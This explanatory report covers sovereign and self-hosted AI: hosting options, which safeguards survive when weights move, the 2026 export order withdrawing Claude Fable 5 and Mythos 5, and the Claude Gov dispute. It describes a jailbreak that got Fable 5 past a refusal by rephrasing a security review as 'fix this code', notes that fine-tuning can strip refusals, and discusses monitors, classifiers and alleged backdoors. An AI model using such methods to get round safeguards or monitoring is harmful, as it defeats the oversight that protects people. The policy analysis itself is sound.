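# Sovereign and self-hosted AI models: why governments and firms want them, and what they mean for safety

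## What a sovereign model is and what its provider can still do

A sovereign AI model is a language model that a state or an organisation controls in some stated respect. The state or organisation may have trained the model, may run somebody else's model on its own computers, or may only have a promise about where its data will stay. Most customers have none of these forms of control. They rent a model from the company that made it (the provider), which can watch how they use it, replace it with another version, or end the service.

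*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, as a main promoter of sovereign AI. Huang told a conference in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build it. Governments have taken different approaches. Singapore funded SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia, and a Swiss public project trained the model Apertus, while Australia signed a twelve-month contract with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT.

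The choice matters for safety because a provider can also use its control over a rented model to prevent harm. It can switch the model off to stop a customer who misuses it, or withdraw a version with a dangerous fault. Once a customer is independent, nobody outside can do either.

### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without telling the company that trained it. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

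Most customers use a model without handling its weights. Their software sends requests to the provider's computers and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), and they usually pay by the amount of text. A customer that wants a model to behave differently can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a ministry's vocabulary, and it can also change which requests the model refuses.

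An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Without those, someone who holds the weights can run and adjust the model but cannot rebuild it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on openly built search systems, gives this as a reason why weights alone may not bring enough control. An organisation that runs a model for its own users is the operator. It is self-hosting if it holds the weights and runs the model on computers it controls.

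### Five forms of hosting

The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model*, treats control as a matter of who runs the computation and who can see, stop or change it. The provider's powers to see the computation and to change or withdraw the model weaken at different points as hosting moves closer to the customer, so this section follows them through the main hosting options.

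In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort governments' options into buying, building and hybrids of the two. Some of them have first-hand experience of building, having worked on SEA-LION and Apertus. They recommend no single route, and they stress that countries with a national model still use commercial ones for ordinary work.

The quickest option is to buy access to a shared API. This needs almost no hardware, but the data has to leave the government's networks, and the provider can raise the price, change how the system performs or suspend the service without warning. Lu and colleagues note that the big commercial providers replace or retire versions within months to roughly a year. According to Thoughtworks, one provider will shut down two model families in January 2027. The major providers do not train on paying business customers' data by default, but how long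 they keep it is negotiable.

A customer can pay instead for a dedicated instance, a copy of the model that a cloud company reserves for it. The model version then stays the same. Lu and colleagues write that sensitive data never leaves a controlled environment under this arrangement, but that claim is too strong if an American company runs the cloud. Microsoft lets customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so that it cannot read what they store. But a model works on readable text, so the prompt is readable inside the machine during inference unless the hardware shields it. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably interpret that promise as an admission that the companies could be subject to such an order. In France, two local companies,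 S3NS and Bleu, operate clouds themselves on Google's and Microsoft's technology, which puts more distance between the customer and the American companies.

The third form is the provider's locked software running on hardware the customer owns. The provider seals the weights so that the customer cannot copy or alter them. Lu and colleagues group this form with the dedicated instance under private deployments. It deserves its own category because the machines can be air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from the internet and other outside networks, and a provider cannot monitor or switch off a model it has no connection to. However, Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how complete the separation is in practice, and about whether European defence agencies that depend heavily on American cloud companies remain exposed to a "kill switch".

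When the customer holds the weights, the provider has no technical power over the model. A government can hold the weights by licensing a commercial base model and fine-tuning it in a secure environment, which Lu and colleagues class as a hybrid, or by adapting an open-weight model, which they class as building. The provider can still have legal power through the licence. When Singapore began SEA-LION, the licence of Meta's LLaMA-1 forbade commercial use. The team wanted companies to use its work, so it trained its own small models from scratch instead.

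Training a model from scratch removes the need for an outside model provider, but the developer still depends on chip suppliers. US export controls on Nvidia's products, for example, delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

The table gives the usual position for each form. In the first three rows a contract can shift any of the entries.

| Form of hosting | Pathway | Can the provider see use? | Can it change the model? | Can it withdraw the model? |
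|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API | Buy | Yes, every request reaches its computers | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes, at once |
| Dedicated instance in a cloud | Buy | In part, depending on contract, encryption and who operates the cloud | Rarely without notice, until the version retires | Yes, by ending the service |
| Provider's locked software on the customer's hardware | Buy | Not if the site is air-gapped | Only through updates that the customer installs | Not remotely if the site is air-gapped, but a licence can run out |
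| Weights held by the customer | Hybrid or build | No | No, it can only offer a new version | No, though a licence may restrict lawful use |
| Model trained by the customer | Build | There is no outside provider | There is no outside provider | There is no outside provider, but chip and cloud suppliers can refuse service |

The last two rows assume that the customer also controls the computers. If the customer runs its own weights in a rented cloud, the cloud company can still cut off its access.

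Customers can also move back up the table. After its first version, the SEA-LION team went back to adapting other developers' open models, because training at the new scale had become impractical for a government team with limited data it could legally use. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes how a model that starts out sovereign can gradually pick up foreign dependencies through updates, further training on user feedback and links to outside services.

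### Which safeguards move with the weights

Providers build some limits on misuse into the model itself. During training, a model learns to refuse certain requests, such as one for working malware. These model safeguards are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. Service safeguards run separately on the provider's computers, and include filters that check requests and answers, logs, identity checks on accounts, and bans. A customer that takes the weights and runs them elsewhere does not get the provider's service safeguards.

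Model safeguards therefore survive the move to self-hosting, but only as long as the new holder wants them. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try to train the refusals out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. It recommends research on making models reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities and on tracing harmful models already in circulation. Locked software is a middle case because the customer cannot reach the weights, so the refusals stay in place. The provider can also ship a filter in the same package, but nobody at the provider reads the logs if the site is air-gapped.

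The operator has to supply the remaining safeguards. Lu and colleagues list protection against misuse, data theft and prompt injection (text planted in a document or web page to hijack a model's instructions), along with access controls and logs that an auditor can check. A competent ministry may do some of this better than a foreign company, since it knows which staff have reason to ask about which subjects. But unlike a provider, it cannot compare activity across thousands of unrelated customers to spot one attacker behind many accounts. And if the operator itself misuses the model, no outsider is in a position to notice.

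Lu and colleagues argue for private deployment partly because no third party can access the data flowing through the system. This improves confidentiality but reduces oversight, because a provider cannot find misuse in prompts it cannot read.

Around the 2024 US election, OpenAI acted against deepfakes, steered users to authoritative sources and disrupted groups that were abusing its service. Lu and colleagues mention this to show that a private company's rules can shape a country's political debate, and that a government with its own model could set those rules itself. But disrupting abusers is also a typical service safeguard, and it works only where the provider can see accounts and close them.

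### The dispute over the word "sovereign"

Sellers and buyers use "sovereign" for arrangements in every row of the table. In 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a version of OpenAI's tools for the public sector. As TechRadar reported in *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI* (2025), the plan was to run it on SAP's Delos Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure. The offer combined an American model and American cloud technology with a German operator and European data rules. Others use the word to mean self-sufficiency in AI development, a goal that Meinhardt and colleagues call practically impossible. Operational control lies between the two. It is the ability to decide how at least some parts of the system run and to keep them running.

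Governments also differ in their aims. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, where a proposed law would keep foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both AWS and the Chinese company Alibaba so that it can leave either one, though this exposes it to two foreign legal systems. Companies tend to have narrower aims. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that his clients "have mostly data residency concerns", meaning concerns about which country their data is stored in (*The hidden cost of sovereign AI*, 2026).

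*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. A state can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty, for example, when its law governs the data centre but a foreign company decides whether the model inside keeps working.

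Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture and write in a personal capacity, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and give it a score:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N stand for a country's control over data, computing, models and norms (the languages and values that it builds in), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The factors w add up to 1 and express how much the government cares about each. Control over models has a formula of its own:

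M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}

Here x is spending on models, a is how effectively the country turns money into capacity, and θ is how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. Spending on models alone brings diminishing returns, and the last term is zero if a country lacks either data or computing.

The score helps to explain why people disagree about the word, since two governments with the same assets will get different scores if their priorities differ. But it is a poor measure of the risk that a provider withdraws its model. Because the score is a sum, strong control over data can make up for weak control over the model, yet a ministry that stores all its records domestically still loses its service when the provider switches the model off.

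Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. By June 2026 they had counted 25 countries with Nvidia "AI factories", which are ready-made data centres for AI, and 18 national projects under OpenAI's programme for governments. Nvidia promises countries ownership of the whole apparatus, while OpenAI sells access and argues that most countries could not achieve true independence in models anyway. The brief credits these offers with real benefits, such as keeping public records in the country and giving local developers their first access to advanced chips. Its main finding is that the offers usually change how countries depend on the sellers but seldom end that dependence, which critics call "sovereignty washing". HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors advises Google, which if anything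 makes the brief's criticism of those companies more credible.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) object to selling sovereignty at all, arguing that the companies that sell it also get to define it. They compare the offers with twentieth-century oil concessions. In Iran, the British company that held the concession answered disputes with increasingly intricate royalty formulas, and the talks stayed on those formulas instead of British control of the oil. The closest modern parallel they give is NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models. The code is open, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year per Nvidia chip, so a country that learns to build models with NeMo also comes to depend on Nvidia. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to extract something the host country had, while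 AI companies present themselves as bringing something it lacks.

Both studies rely mostly on announcements and marketing, which show what companies promise but are poor evidence of what a customer could do in a dispute. The contracts would be better evidence, but governments often keep them confidential.

### Why customers want control

Five motives recur.

- Continuity of access worries customers who have seen a supplier go dark, as on 12 June 2026, when US export controls led to a brief worldwide suspension of two models from the American company Anthropic, an episode that an opinion article in Daily Sabah, *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), uses to argue for open weights in Türkiye.
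- Confidentiality and jurisdiction matter because data held by a foreign company may fall under foreign law, including the US CLOUD Act, which can reach data that American companies store abroad.
- Language and values came to the fore in South Korea after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position.
- Cost favours an in-house system only when use is heavy and steady, since a rented model charges for every request and an owned one costs money even when idle.
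- Industrial policy, the hope that a home-grown AI sector will pay off in growth, is the main motive in the Middle East and much of Asia, according to Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*.

These motives require different amounts of control, as the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues of sovereign AI in general. A dedicated instance in a domestic data centre is enough for a customer that cares only about where its data is stored. Fine-tuning may be enough for one that wants a model to handle Korean or Khmer better. A customer that fears being cut off needs at least air-gapped software, and if it also wants protection against an expiring licence, it needs weights that it can legally keep using.

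## The US order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, withdraw two language models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer in the world. Customers lost access whether they rented the models directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company, and most waited almost three weeks to get it back.

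### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8.

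At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times (2026) reprinted its report. Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by midnight, but its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

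Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, and the public still had neither model.

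The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and to customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft a little later. The foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Access no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still working out with the government which other partners, American and foreign, could have the model.

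### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered only foreign nationals, whether they were abroad or in the United States. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign researchers therefore needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto did.

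The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. Analysts at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that people open an account with little more than an email address. An IP address gives a rough location but not citizenship, and anyone can disguise it with cheap software.

A check at login would still have missed many users. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many requests reach a model through other software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, whose users the provider never sees. Some of that software moves to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. The lawyers advised clients to search their systems for anything that still pointed to the two models.

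Customers who reached the models through AWS and other cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the duty to comply lay with Anthropic as the supplier, not with the cloud companies or their customers. A European company that stored all its data in Europe and held its own encryption keys would have lost Fable 5 like anyone else. An air-gapped copy would have kept running, though the customer would still have needed a licence to pass it to a new foreign user.

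One customer, Legion, went to court. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and its predecessor still worked, but Legion argued that any time without the best model would put it behind competitors. Legion dropped the case by 7 July, after the government had rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

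### The legal basis

The United States normally changes its export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can bypass that process by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence, effective immediately. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

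Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identify two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

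Applying these powers to a model behind an API was new. Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An API user receives answers but none of the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. Cloud companies based their compliance on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, evidently because its members thought BIS did not have it yet.

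The closest precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, but it did not apply to people who only used the models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

Three days after the shutdown Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the answer depends on what exactly the government wants to control:

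- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the servers during ordinary use, so a control on weights would hardly touch customers. It would mainly hit Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the fault.
- Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled information. That would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers.
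- Access of any kind is the broadest target and the hardest to justify, since it was far from clear that remote use is an export at all.

The order's legality therefore depended partly on how badly Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing two weeks later when the letter's contents were known, accepted that foreign intelligence services might want these models. But they found no precedent for using a regulation about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner in the world. This seems to be the order's weakest point. The government could reply that a user in a friendly country might pass answers on to China, but an American could do the same, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

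In a letter on 18 June, House members asked the Commerce Department to name every authority it had relied on and explain how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Most of the public account of what went wrong comes from Anthropic. The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose version Rozenshtein summarises. A partner whom both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes this. It says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to Elly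 Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new model. It also said that governments should have the power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law.

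On 30 June, Anthropic gave more detail, saying that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The first statement had not mentioned the code. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit.

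Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the research paper at Anthropic's request. According to CEPA, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Moussouris concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity, because defenders find and fix flaws this way every day.

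If Anthropic's comparison is right, the shutdown took away only what attackers could get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result and chose Moussouris as the reviewer. The Center for AI Safety makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had decided that this model was too dangerous to offer publicly without its safeguards, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on how well those safeguards held. A jailbreak that unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 would have justified acting within hours, but the public evidence does not suggest that Amazon's method did this.

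Anthropic fixed the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. By Anthropic's count, it stops Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small jailbreak would reach only harmless material. The classifier runs as part of Anthropic's service, so users did not have to install anything.

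### Thirty days of stored prompts

Anthropic also began requiring Fable 5 customers to let it store their data for 30 days. Stored records let the provider look back for an attacker who tried dozens of wordings or spread the work over several accounts. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the rule as one part of a layered defence, in which safeguards are meant to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, and monitoring to catch the ones that still succeed. The company admitted that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

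The rule is a problem for customers who cannot easily let an outside company keep their prompts. A law firm working on a confidential merger has to let Anthropic keep a copy for a month or use a weaker model. For a foreign ministry outside the United States, the copy is also held by an American company, and American courts may be able to obtain it. The case for monitoring gets stronger as models become more capable, so buyers of the most capable models should expect more of it. Customers who will not accept this have a reason to move to models that no provider monitors, and if many do, monitoring will cover less of the world's AI use.

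### Revocable access as a security risk

Politicians in allied countries reacted within days. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on models that another country might turn off from one day to the next, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been loosening its controls on chips for China while cutting off close allies. The White House had also ordered its own security agencies a week earlier to make sure no company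 could disable AI they depend on.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, turned this complaint into an argument about national security. Their article is a draft that they published without peer review, and its main steps are these:

1. Advanced models are becoming useful in both cyberattack and defence. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. On the defending side, Google's Big Sleep system found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database in time for its developers to repair it before an attack.
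2. A foreign government can end access to these models without notice. Contracts offer little protection, because the provider has not failed to deliver but is obeying the law.
3. Attackers keep much of their capability, since they can use open-weight models or disguised accounts.

A country can therefore lose the best tools for defence while its attackers keep nearly equivalent ones. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a government can restore access selectively, as the exemptions of 26 June did. They think Washington could in future ask for concessions in return for access, such as limits on cooperation with China.

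They describe the danger as prospective. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and a government with a small budget gains more by fixing those than by training a model. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which repairs to make first, does not need the most advanced model.

Anthropic's own tests weaken their case further. If older models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, defenders who fell back on Opus 4.8 lost little on tasks of that kind. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 lost more. Anthropic says no other model finds and exploits software flaws as effectively, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

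Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe paid for Galileo despite its long alliance with Washington, while Russia restored its older GLONASS system and China developed BeiDou. The three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think that allies never fully believe a promise of continued access, and that such promises are even less credible for AI because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors.

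The comparison explains why allies want an alternative, but it is a poor guide to whether they can have one, because a satellite system remains useful for many years after launch, whereas a language model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They accept that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to training such models independently. They advise using at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight fallback on domestic computers. They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

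### Was it an exception?

One counterargument is that the June order was short and unusual. Customers lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and could use older models in the meantime. The order applied to one company, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The government also had reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would resist frequent bans.

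Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked, and they see signs of a pattern. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release, and according to the R Street Institute it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A Tech Policy Press article calls the result a de facto licensing regime for American models.

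These events are better evidence of control before release than of sudden withdrawals. OpenAI's customers had to wait for GPT-5.6 but lost nothing they were already using, and a late launch is much easier to plan around than a shutdown on a Friday evening. The June order is still the only case of a sudden withdrawal, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they generalise from it. One case is a weak reason to spend billions on training a national model, but it is enough to justify a tested fallback for a critical service, because losing a model for a few days during an attack could do great harm.

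### What followed

The order ended, but no clear rules followed. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. But the scale is the companies' proposal and does not bind the Commerce Department.

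After Fable 5's return, analysts at Constellation Research concluded that the government still had no set process for approving models. Woodward and Rogoyski were still calling for criteria and guarantees to allies in a draft that cites events up to August.

The next large step came in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, effective 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for such chips if they rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Lawyers at WilmerHale write in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS appears to be claiming authority over remote computing services, although it had earlier advised that export rules did not cover them. The June letter had relied on a similarly broad reading of the law, but this time the government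 published its rule and invited comments.

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal gives users of American models little extra security, since Lutnick's letter had not relied on that control.

The rule makes independence harder for some countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need an American licence, except for some buyers with American parent companies. If a government in one of these countries responds to the June shutdown by running a model on its own computers, it may need the US government's permission to buy the chips.

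## Claude on US classified networks

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every request went to a service that Anthropic could close. Since March 2025, however, the Pentagon had run Claude Gov, a group of Claude models for national security work, on systems that Anthropic could not enter. In early 2026, months before the export order, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over which uses Anthropic's terms should allow. The resulting lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence about what a provider can still do to a model after handing it over.

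### The two excluded uses

According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. It got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Pentagon uses that it didn't allow ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

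In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defense), required a similar clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

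Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to weapons would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, but a promise to use Claude lawfully would not resolve the concern about surveillance, which is partly about gaps in the law.

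Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

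### The supply chain risk designations

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, an order the government later admitted had no legal basis. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that CEPA says was historically reserved for foreign adversaries and had never been applied to an American company.

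Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference between them decided the lawsuits. A 2010 procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal court in California and the one under the 2018 law in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

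### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain hidden backdoors, and that it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, described a very different arrangement in a declaration to the California court.

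Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, it cannot access the model or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

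Anthropic also cannot alter the model or shut it down. The weights stay fixed after delivery, so the model does not drift. Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company patches a program, and instead has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before a new model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

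Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the Pentagon, which controls the systems and was well placed to show that a backdoor existed, offered no evidence of one. The Pentagon's lawyers eventually accepted that Anthropic has no access after deployment and that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they also dropped the claim in Washington. This is good evidence that a provider can be shut out completely, even an American company serving its own government.

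The Pentagon fell back on a narrower claim, that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery to suit its own moral views. Testing makes such a change harder to hide but cannot rule it out, because testers see only how the model responds to the prompts they try. Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, said that many suppliers of defence software could secretly add unwanted functions. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to any vendor that replaces Anthropic.

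### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law deals with covert sabotage and does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms.

Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the government was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

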